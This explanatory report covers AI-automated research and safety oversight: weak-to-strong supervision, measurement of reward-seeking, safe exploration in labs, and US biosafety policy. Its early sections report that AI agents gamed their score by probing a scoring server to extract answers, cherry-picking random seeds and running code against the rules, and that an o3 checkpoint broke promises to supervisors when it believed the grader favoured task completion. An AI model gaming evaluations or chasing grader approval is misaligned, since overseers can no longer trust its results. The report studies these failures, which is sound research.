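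The problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered,

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the result is 0.5.

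Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own computing environment, and shared findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned only a score. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

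The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because they could submit as many attempts as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let the agents practise on the final test.

The agents did best when people gave each one a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of stages. When they could organise their own work, they tested an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

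Several of the agents' successes came in directions the researchers had expected to fail, so an overseer who approved only plans that looked promising might have blocked them. But when the team had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, many that sounded principled failed when tested.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues describe four:

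- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the programming task, one worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of these groups were more often correct.
- Some agents repeated a training run with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next one.
- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed one prediction, left the rest alone and checked whether the score rose. They used this on the five examples they were least sure about.
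- On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn this from the teacher.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used tricks.

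As a stronger check, the team tried the agents' two best methods from the chat task on new problems in mathematics and programming. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at programming, because the method relied on an ability that the strong model had for mathematics but largely lacked for code.

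The team also tried one method in Anthropic's own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the model's knowledge was too simple. According to the technical report, this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best method's 0.97, although the summary calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would do at that scale.

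Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward AI agents only for outcomes, because the reward would not favour ideas that people can follow. They suggest also training the agents to produce work that people can understand, which would restore some human judgement of the process.

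### Which research has a score?

Most research problems lack a measure as clear as the one these agents were given. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measure improved. In normal science, they judge vaguer questions, such as whether an interpretation fits the data, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue.

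Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal proofs can check, because people have a good record of judging it. They have a much weaker record on conceptual questions, where disagreements can last for generations. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental safety research first and use it to test methods such as debate, which could then help people judge conceptual work.

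The fast progress Anthropic's agents made on a problem with a clear score supports the first part of this argument. Their work also shows that even a clear score can be gamed. Carlsmith expects AI systems to game evaluations and considers such failures more dangerous in safety research than in capabilities research. An error in the case for a system's safety might not be noticed in time, whereas a failed training run can be repeated.

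Choosing an experiment could count as either normal science or conceptual research. Carlsmith lists the question of what to try next under normal science, but also counts research as conceptual when nobody can test it before the evaluation is due, even if the answer will eventually become known. Approving an experiment in advance meets that second description, though earlier experiments offer some guidance.

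Carlsmith also points out that how much evidence a piece of work provides depends on who produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob seems unable to invent such a story. If Bob were far more intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, the detail in an AI's research plan is weaker evidence if the AI could have written an equally convincing case for a poor experiment.

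### Training a model to please its grader

An AI might write such a case because training has taught it to seek approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so watching them work doesn't tell them apart.

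Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and the developers preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then did what it believed its grader preferred, the difference in their behavior measured reward-seeking.

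They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could only complete its programming task by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
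|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version's honesty depended mostly on the grader's preference, so it usually broke its promise when it believed the leadership wanted honesty and usually kept it when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost.

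The same trend appeared with harmless choices of programming style. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's sensitivity to the grader rose during training, while its preferences between users, developers and an invented European law changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the cheating model's average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The increase was smaller for a second cheating model, from 2 points to 15.

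The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, which are far simpler than planning research. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. The method recovered the known preferences of models that the team had trained to please a particular party, though a model trained to please users often still favoured the grader.

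MONA removes the reward for setting up a later trick, but when the overseer grades plans by approval, a reward-seeking AI would still try to work out what the overseer likes to see. This might do little harm in mathematics, where the overseer can check each step. But when nobody can tell whether a hypothesis is right, a plan that only looks good can earn as much approval as a good one. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, but they did not test a model trained on approval.

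Outcome rewards are vulnerable to the same tendency, and the agents that extracted answers from Anthropic's server were pursuing a score in much the same way. But in that case the team could test a method on new data and see it fail, as the second-best method did on programming. An overseer can test an approved plan this way only by running it.

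## How can a system explore safely when the danger shows only in the result?

An overseer who can test a plan only by running it can still choose where to start. A chemist with an unfamiliar reaction might start at a temperature known to be safe, take a reading, and raise the temperature only if the reading is safely below a set limit. Safe exploration turns this habit into a rule that software can follow. It requires an instrument that can measure the danger and a limit that the measurement must not cross.

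### How SafeOpt decides what it may try

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation that looks for the best setting while trying never to test an unsafe one. Before it starts, people give it the safety limit, at least one setting they know is safe, and a slope bound, which is the fastest the measured quantity can change as the setting changes.

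For a hazard that must stay below a limit, SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some already certified setting x satisfies

u(x) + L × d(x, x′) ≤ limit,

where u(x) is the highest value the hazard could plausibly have at x, L is the slope bound, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings. Sui and colleagues write the rule for a quantity that must stay above a threshold, such as a patient's comfort, which reverses the signs.

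Suppose the pressure in a reactor must not exceed 50 units. The pressure reads 20 at 50 °C, and the chemist believes it can rise by at most 2 units per degree. At 65 °C it could be at most 20 + 2 × 15 = 50, so SafeOpt certifies every setting from 50 to 65 °C as safe. If it next measures 28 at 60 °C, it can extend the range to 71 °C, because 28 + 2 × 11 = 50. Noisy readings shrink the range. If the first reading could be wrong by 3 units, the true pressure could be 23, so SafeOpt can certify settings only up to 63.5 °C from that reading.

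Suppose the pressure actually rises by 5 units per degree. At 65 °C it would reach 20 + 5 × 15 = 95, almost twice the limit. Only settings up to 56 °C would be safe, so the certificate would be false even though the arithmetic was correct. A test at 55 °C would give a reading of 45 and expose the mistake in time, but SafeOpt doesn't necessarily move in small steps. Among the certified settings that might give the best result or enlarge the safe range, it picks the one with the most uncertain prediction, which can easily be at the far edge.

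If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt keeps the whole campaign within the limit with a probability that people choose beforehand, such as 95%. It also finds, eventually, a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. A better setting may exist beyond a dangerous region, but SafeOpt can't cross that region to find it. Sui and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation therapy for spinal injuries, but not on chemistry.

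The original version of SafeOpt applies the safety limit to the same quantity it optimises. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes a more general form that measures performance and safety separately, so a laboratory could maximise yield while limiting pressure.

### Where the slope bound comes from

A chemist could avoid the false certificate by assuming a steeper slope, but she could then try fewer settings at first. With a bound of 10 units per degree, the first reading would certify settings only up to 53 °C. In simulations, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that methods like SafeOpt could explore poorly when the bound was too high or too low.

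The slope isn't the only thing people have to know. SafeOpt predicts the hazard with a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that assumes similar settings give similar results. It then puts a range around each prediction,

prediction ± β × uncertainty,

and the guarantee requires these ranges to contain the true values at every setting and in every round. To calculate a large enough β, people need a bound on how complicated the unknown function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that such a bound is very hard to derive from what people usually know in practice. Every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a rule of thumb for β instead, which voids the guarantee. A common choice is simply 2.

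Fiedler and colleagues offer a version whose safety doesn't depend on the complexity bound, but it still needs a correct slope bound, so it wouldn't have protected the chemist who assumed 2 when the true value was 5. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites safety violations caused by wrong model settings, and adds that the right settings are not always clear for a truly unknown function. An overseer with an untried hypothesis faces the same difficulty.

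Some hazards give no gradual warning. According to *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, an August 2026 review, a material's behaviour can change abruptly when it melts, stops dissolving or starts to degrade. A standard model may smooth over the jump and understate its uncertainty nearby. If a reaction were steady at 64 °C and ran away at 66 °C, for example, the readings below 64 °C would look reassuring.

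Settings that give good results may also lie close to dangerous ones. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* looked at many real-world benchmark problems in which some designs fail, and in all of them the best design was on the boundary between working and failing designs. If the same is true of a laboratory's problem, a search for the best recipe will move towards the settings where a small error in the slope bound does the most harm.

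### Experiments that may simply fail

Most of the recent work in chemistry and materials science concerns a milder problem, in which nobody knows beforehand whether an experiment will produce a usable result. A molecule may be impossible to make, or a film may peel off before anyone can measure it. Researchers call this an unknown feasibility constraint.

The usual approach is to train a second model on past successes and failures, then multiply its prediction by the ordinary score:

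new score = usefulness × probability that the experiment works.

The software can score each recipe by multiplying its usefulness by its chance of working. A recipe with a usefulness of 10 and a 30% chance of working scores 3, while one with a usefulness of 5 and a 90% chance scores 4.5, so the software picks the second, safer recipe. It can instead exclude every recipe whose chance of working is below a set minimum. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* recommends this stricter rule when a failed experiment would be expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from.

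Even the stricter rule is weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee, whose probability covers the entire campaign. If each experiment has exactly a 99% chance of staying within the limit, and outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 experiments is 63%.

The review describes several uses. In one, software maximised the growth rate of thin silicon films while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges. Others involved heat-resistant alloys and electrosprayed polymer particles. In these cases, violating a constraint meant a poor or unusable product.

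In *Anubis*, Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing experiments when some will fail and no one knows in advance which. They tested the methods on artificial problems and on two searches simulated with data from earlier studies, one for stable perovskites (crystals of interest for solar cells) and one for drug molecules that chemists could make. Methods that balanced promise against the risk of failure produced more valid experiments on average than simpler methods, and found the best candidates at least as fast. When only a small part of the search space was infeasible, the simpler methods, such as recording each failure as though it had given the worst result seen so far, often did just as well.

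These methods need some experiments to fail in order to learn where failures happen. Hickman and colleagues assume that a failure is inconvenient rather than catastrophic, and they treat safe optimisation as a separate problem. In their setting, a failed experiment returns only the fact that it failed, and a successful one doesn't show how close it came to failing. SafeOpt can stop short of a limit because it uses measurements that show how close the limit is, such as a pressure of 45 when the limit is 50.

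### Hazards that nobody measures

SafeOpt therefore suits a hazard that changes gradually and that an instrument can measure while it is still mild, such as reactor pressure or a patient's discomfort during stimulation. It doesn't protect against a hazard that isn't measured. If the reaction in the example also produced a toxic gas, SafeOpt could keep the pressure below 50 throughout the campaign while the gas built up.

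An instrument can also miss something it is supposed to detect. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The laboratory identified products by mass, so it couldn't tell the two apart, and the system used the mixture in the next reactions. The main damage was scientific, and adding a second type of measurement made a repeat less likely. But any safety calculation based only on the first instrument would have been for the wrong substance.

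Overlooking an explanation, such as the bacteria in the yeast laboratory, usually only wastes time, but an overlooked hazard can injure someone before anybody thinks to measure it.

### When the total loss stays small

SafeOpt tries to prevent every violation. The low-stakes argument, on which the debate safety case relies, accepts that an AI will make some bad choices and limits what they cost in total. Buhl and colleagues give the limit as a formula. Compared with a system that always does what its developers want, the total loss is of order

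ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the largest loss that any single decision can cause, k is the delay before the developers retrain the system, and T is the number of decisions.

Suppose a bad choice of experiment wastes at most $100 of materials, the developers correct the system after every 10 experiments, and the campaign runs to 10,000. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit on total waste is 100 × 10 × √10,000 = $100,000, or $10 per experiment. For a million experiments the limit is $1 million, or $1 per experiment. The limit per experiment falls because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. The feasibility methods in *Anubis* make sense for a similar reason, since each failure wastes little and the next choice can take it into account.

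The formula still holds when a single experiment could do irreversible damage, but the limit it gives is too high to be reassuring. If one bad choice could destroy a $50 million building, ρ becomes $50 million and the limit for 10,000 experiments rises to $50 billion. Faster correction would not solve the problem, because even if the developers retrained the system after every experiment, so that k was 1, the first bad choice could already destroy the building.

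A delayed hazard also weakens the argument. Developers can't correct a choice until they know it was bad, so if a contaminant takes 500 experiments to show its effects, k is effectively at least 500. Buhl and colleagues also assume a perfect training objective, in which the training score reflects every loss. That score would omit any harm from a gas that nobody measured. In their example, resetting the data centre keeps ρ low for many kinds of mistakes, but a laboratory has no equivalent way to undo a fire or recover an escaped organism.

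### Limits that software enforces

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, proposes to keep an AI's mistakes from reaching the equipment. People first write down the conditions under which the laboratory may operate, such as maximum temperatures, incompatible chemicals and places where a robot arm must not go. Software then checks each proposed operation in this order:

1. Record the request and the AI's reasons for it.
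2. Reserve the equipment and read its current state.
3. Simulate the whole operation, including the intermediate stages.
4. Check the simulation against the written limits.
5. Run the operation, and stop if the readings depart from the prediction.
6. Confirm that the equipment ended up in the expected state.

If a check fails, the software aborts the operation and logs the reason. In the main example, an AI proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle, so the software rejects the request. The AI then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

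A separate controller acts during the run. For a temperature limit, its rule can take the form

permitted rise per minute = γ × (limit − current temperature).

With γ at 0.1 and a limit of 80 °C, the reactor may warm by up to 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, but only 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C. If the AI's command would heat it faster, the controller makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the rule. This works only if the controls are strong enough. If the reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, no permitted command will keep the reactor below the limit.

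The framework also increases an AI's independence in steps. It defines six levels, from 0, where people do all the work and the AI advises, to 5, full autonomy, which it describes as currently out of reach. A system that works under continuous human monitoring without incident, typically for hundreds of successful operations, moves on to working alone within strict limits. If an incident occurs, it automatically drops back to a lower level.

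A few hundred operations without an accident are good evidence against common accidents but not against rare ones. If 1% of operations caused an accident, 300 in a row would be accident-free only about 5% of the time. If one in 10,000 did, 300 in a row would be accident-free 97% of the time. The record also covers only the kinds of operations the system has already performed, while an AI that chooses its own experiments will keep proposing new kinds.

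*Safe-SDL* is mostly a proposal, and its evidence comes from safety benchmarks and laboratory software that other groups built. In the benchmarks, language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards, which supports the case for outside checks. Some related systems use parts of the design. Osprey, for example, requires a person to approve each plan before it reaches the hardware. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst case a documented intervention, but its version note defers empirical results from deployment to future versions. The paper defines measures such as incidents per hour and the share of safe operations wrongly blocked, but reports no trial comparing laboratories with and without the framework.

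The simulation step is also least reliable for unfamiliar experiments, which need it most. To predict how hot a reaction will get, the software needs figures for how much heat the reaction releases and how quickly. Nobody may have these figures for a new reaction, in which case *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions until experiments supply better data. The paper lists AI-generated hypotheses as an open problem because safety checks would have to cover a whole research programme as well as each experiment in it.

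### What a simulation caught and what it missed

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulation check on real equipment. Its system, VERID, draws on *Safe-SDL* and keeps a digital model of a robotic laboratory, including the volume in each well and the position of each pipette tip. An AI agent's instructions must pass a simulated run on a copy of this model before the robot can carry them out.

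In one task, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips at once into a trough of dye. The simulation rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven tips, and the robot mixed the dye without a collision.

The eighth channel, which had stayed out of the trough, then looked faulty because its readings were 28% to 47% lower than the others. When the agent repeated the mixing with the first channel left out instead, the low reading moved to the first channel. The eighth channel had been accurate, and the seven tips used for mixing had picked up a film of dye that added about 41% to the amount they later delivered. The simulation had correctly approved the seven-tip plan as physically possible, but it could not represent dye clinging to the inside of a tip.

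A second error passed the check. In a series of dilutions, each step was supposed to carry half the dye forward, but about 70% went forward because the dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements and suspected poor mixing. A person then found the specific cause in video taken from the side.

VERID therefore prevented a collision, while real runs revealed how the liquids behaved. Delley and colleagues used only food dyes and water, so both surprises were harmless. Their system also has rules against mixing incompatible chemicals, but tests with coloured water can't show how well those rules would prevent a dangerous reaction.

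### What laboratories still lack

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026) reviews the wider field. It is a roadmap from AISLE, a network that aims to connect autonomous laboratories, and it scores 14 goals the network set a year earlier. None had been fully achieved. Six were partly achieved, seven remained open, and one had changed because the technology had advanced. The open goals include fault-tolerant shared computing and digital models of laboratories, such as the model VERID uses.

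Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that AI systems can now propose discoveries faster than anyone can verify them. Most instruments still lack a standard control interface, so connecting them to common software is laborious. When an agent at one institution runs equipment at another, it is often unclear who is responsible for an accident. The roadmap adds four goals, including checks at every stage of an experiment and a reliable way to identify AI agents that work across institutions.

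Some laboratories are also starting to discard data before anybody has examined it. Large instruments produce so much that software filters it immediately, and nobody can recover what the filter removes. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to record what they removed and why. This would help an investigator who later suspects a hazard whose signs the filter wasn't designed to keep.

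They recommend checking any high-consequence action against measurements the agent doesn't control, because an agent may reason well from false beliefs about the laboratory. In the reactor example, an independent pressure gauge could reveal a faulty main sensor, but it could not detect the toxic gas. They also recommend that an agent's freedom depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and grow only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

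Under that principle, an agent could choose freely among dye mixtures, but a person must approve each new high-pressure reaction. Someone still has to judge beforehand which actions are reversible. According to the roadmap, screening remains largely voluntary at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment.

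## How do biosafety committees judge research whose results are unknown?

American biologists have needed approval for certain experiments since the 1970s, usually from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), a local body that reviews biological research at a university, hospital or company. Its members assess how dangerous the materials are, what the researchers plan to do with them, and whether the laboratory could contain them if something went wrong. They rarely know how an experiment will turn out, and the rules don't require them to.

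The rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. The NIH Guidelines (NIH, 2024), last revised in April 2024, cover recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that people have joined together, copied or made. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that takes NIH money for such research must follow the Guidelines in all its projects of this kind, including those NIH doesn't fund. A company without NIH support can follow them voluntarily.

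### What the committee looks at

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, first assesses its risk. For most work that needs approval, the investigator then sends the committee a registration document describing where the genetic material comes from, what it does, which organism will receive it and how the laboratory will contain it. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It must approve the risk assessment and the containment, but it doesn't have to decide whether the hypothesis is likely to be true or worth testing. Judging scientific merit is mainly the job of the funder's reviewers.

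The assessment starts from a list that sorts disease-causing agents into four risk groups by how much they can harm a healthy adult. Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Agents in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease. Prevention or treatment may exist for group 3 but usually doesn't for group 4.

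Laboratories have four levels of containment, and a biological agent's risk group suggests which level to start from. The investigator and the committee then adjust the level to suit the planned work. For example, an agent that researchers can grow in culture at level 2 may need stricter containment in animal studies. The level also depends on the quantity of the agent, how it spreads and whether a vaccine is available. No formula combines these factors, and NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

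The kind of approval a project needs depends on its category. The table gives some examples.

| What the Guidelines require | Examples |
|---|---|
| Approval from both NIH and the IBC before the work starts | Some transfers of drug resistance to microbes, work with certain very potent toxins |
| Approval from the IBC before the work starts | Gene transfer into people, many experiments with agents in risk groups 2 to 4, many experiments with whole animals |
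| Notice to the IBC when the work starts | Some experiments with plants or genetically modified rodents |
| Nothing | Much routine genetic work with baker's yeast and harmless laboratory bacteria |

Researchers who are unsure which category applies should register the work anyway, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

Feeding tests in the yeast laboratory would fall outside the Guidelines because nobody has altered the yeast's DNA. Most genetic changes to the yeast would be exempt. But if the AI proposed adding a gene from a risk group 3 bacterium, the exemption would not apply, and the laboratory would need the committee's approval first, whatever hypothesis about slow growth the experiment was meant to test.

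### Planning for a result nobody knows

Under the NIH Guidelines, researchers and committees deal with unknown results mainly by making cautious assumptions. When researchers combine genetic material from several organisms, NIH advises them to first consider the highest risk group among the sources, and to assume that every sequence will work as it did in its original organism. They must also consider that the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts. If that seems possible, the committee can require stricter containment until someone has assessed the new organism. For gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, NIH suggests considering stricter containment until there are enough safety data to relax it.

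This approach avoids much of the difficulty that reviewers of research ideas face in guessing whether a method will work, because a sealed laboratory protects the people outside it whether the hypothesis is true or false. The laboratory can also contain a hazard that nobody has thought to measure, which the software for safe exploration cannot do.

Containment still depends on a forecast, because the committee sets the containment level before the result is known. If an altered organism turns out to be far more dangerous than its parent, the laboratory may have handled it at too low a level. Containment also gives no protection against a dangerous finding after publication.

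### The mousepox study

The best-known example of such a finding comes from Australia, where mice are a serious farm pest. In 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra reported in the *Journal of Virology* on research towards a contraceptive vaccine for mice. Their project had passed biosafety review. They worked with mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people, and one altered strain proved much deadlier than the original, killing even some vaccinated mice.

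The virus stayed in the laboratory and nobody was hurt, so the containment that the reviewers had approved worked. The finding itself caused the alarm, because mousepox is related to smallpox and someone might misuse the knowledge. The review had addressed the risk of a virus escaping, but not the risk of someone misusing what the researchers might learn.

People disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the result. Two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, replied in the same journal with a letter that drew on earlier published work, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001). If they were right, reviewers could have found the warning signs, perhaps with a more specialised committee or a better literature search. Otherwise, no review beforehand could have identified the result, and the only protection was containment and a rule for what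 to do when something unexpected happens.

In 2004, a committee of the US National Academies responded to this and similar cases in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they started, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective, and proposed that IBCs do the first stage of that review. Reviewers, who had considered what went into an experiment, would now also have to consider what it might produce.

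### The 2026 ban on dangerous research

Judging research before its results are known is central to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and replaces the federal policies on such research issued between 2012 and 2024. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the older frameworks centred on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new one centres on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easier to apply, but it can miss risky research on other pathogens, such as mousepox, which would not have been on a list of dangerous human pathogens.

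The policy names seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or making an immunisation less effective. It counts research as dangerous if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of them and could have significant negative consequences for society. Research meets the first condition if the researchers aim for such an outcome, if the forecast shows a substantial risk of it, or if it occurs, whether or not anyone expected it.

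The mousepox researchers produced a deadlier virus without seeking one. Whether their work carried a substantial risk of doing so depends on how predictable the result was, which is disputed. A similar result today could still bring a project under the ban partway through, because the project would have produced a deadlier virus and the policy counts hazardous information among the possible consequences for society.

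S.854, a bill in the US Senate, uses a different test. Its text on GovInfo defines research of concern by what people can "reasonably" anticipate "based on current understanding". Under that wording, a result that no one could reasonably have anticipated would not count until it had changed what people understood.

A second category, potential dangerous research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes. An institution can receive federal money for it only after outside review. The process has several steps:

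1. The principal investigator states in writing whether the proposal falls into either category.
2. If it may, the investigator and a review group at the institution make a first comparison of its risks and benefits. The group must have at least five members with relevant expertise.
3. If a federal agency is considering the proposal for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent any dangerous outcome.
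4. A single national review body examines these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's group checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.

The review group is separate from the IBC, though the government encourages institutions to include IBC members in it. Its job is broader because it must also estimate the benefits of the research, which depend partly on whether the hypothesis is right. An IBC can usually leave that question open.

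Because forecasts of an experiment's results can be wrong, researchers must also keep assessing their work after it starts. If at any point the work may meet the definition of dangerous research, the principal investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report an unanticipated dangerous result can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

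The policy mentions AI in one passage, on computational research. The White House's science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. Once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent, the ordinary rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government chose to monitor AI in biology rather than prohibit funding for research that uses it. The policy doesn't mention automated laboratories.

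### How likely is too likely?

The policy defines "has the potential" but not "substantial risk". An outcome has the potential to occur if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", even if they aren't confident that it will happen. Outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely don't count.

Reviewers could disagree about which risks are non-trivial. Suppose the experts agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of a dangerous outcome. A reviewer who considers anything above 1% non-trivial would send it for outside review, while one who sets the line at 10% would not. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who supports stricter controls, who thinks the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".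 Another critic in the same article believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the categories are too broad. It warned that shutting down everything they cover would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The 2024 policy had already left many biosafety staff unsure how to apply it.

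A numerical threshold would make the rule clearer but would help only if experts could estimate such probabilities. In SciPredict, experts could often tell which research results were predictable, but the study did not test forecasts of harm. Dangerous outcomes are rare, so reviewers get few chances to learn whether their estimates are accurate.

Funding agencies must review the investigator's statement for every proposal they are considering, and the national review body may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. These government checks could expose a careless or dishonest assessment. They are less likely to catch an honest failure to foresee a result, because the auditors may not foresee it either.

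The policy, dated 20 July, gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the national review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed potential dangerous gain-of-function research as paused until NIH had established its own requirements.

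### The draft NIH Biosafety Policy

NIH is also replacing the Guidelines, and published a draft in August 2026 with its *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft covers laboratory research that involves both a "known or potential risk to human health" and any of several kinds of material, including natural disease-causing agents, genetically modified cells and toxins. Because the risk can be "potential", a project can fall within the policy before anyone has shown that it is harmful. However, the draft's scope still depends on a list of materials, whereas the July policy's scope depends on outcomes.

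A summary of the changes from NIH (2026) includes these:

| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids | Biohazards in general, but not genetically modified plants |
| Approval by one or a few IBC members | Not allowed | Allowed for listed kinds of lower-risk research |
| Lowering the containment level | NIH must approve every case | NIH approves first requests for agents in risk groups 3 and 4, and the IBC approves those for group 2 |
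| Incident reports | Available to the public on request | Institutions must post them all on a public website |

Members who review a low-risk project on the committee's behalf could still refer it to the full committee, according to CITI Program, which trains research staff. For higher-risk work, a missing classification would be a reason for more review. Work with new agents that have no established risk group or recommended containment would need NIH's approval before it starts, according to the grant-services company Granted AI.

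NIH also asked whether risk groups are still a good starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents. A risk group describes the original agent, so it becomes less informative the more researchers change that agent. This matters for AI-chosen experiments because an AI may propose combinations that nobody has classified.

Neither the summary of changes nor NIH's list of questions for the public mentions AI or automated laboratories. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, had asked NIH in March to check where a new policy would duplicate or conflict with existing rules. The comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the 2024 Guidelines will apply until at least June 2027.

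### AutoDNA

On 4 November 2026, while NIH was considering the comments, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA in *Nature*. A user asks for a biology experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents search the literature, select reagents, design the procedure, write the code and operate the instruments. The agents also revise the plan based on the results, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report for China Science Daily.

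In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and later recovered it exactly. The run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations. People mainly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026).

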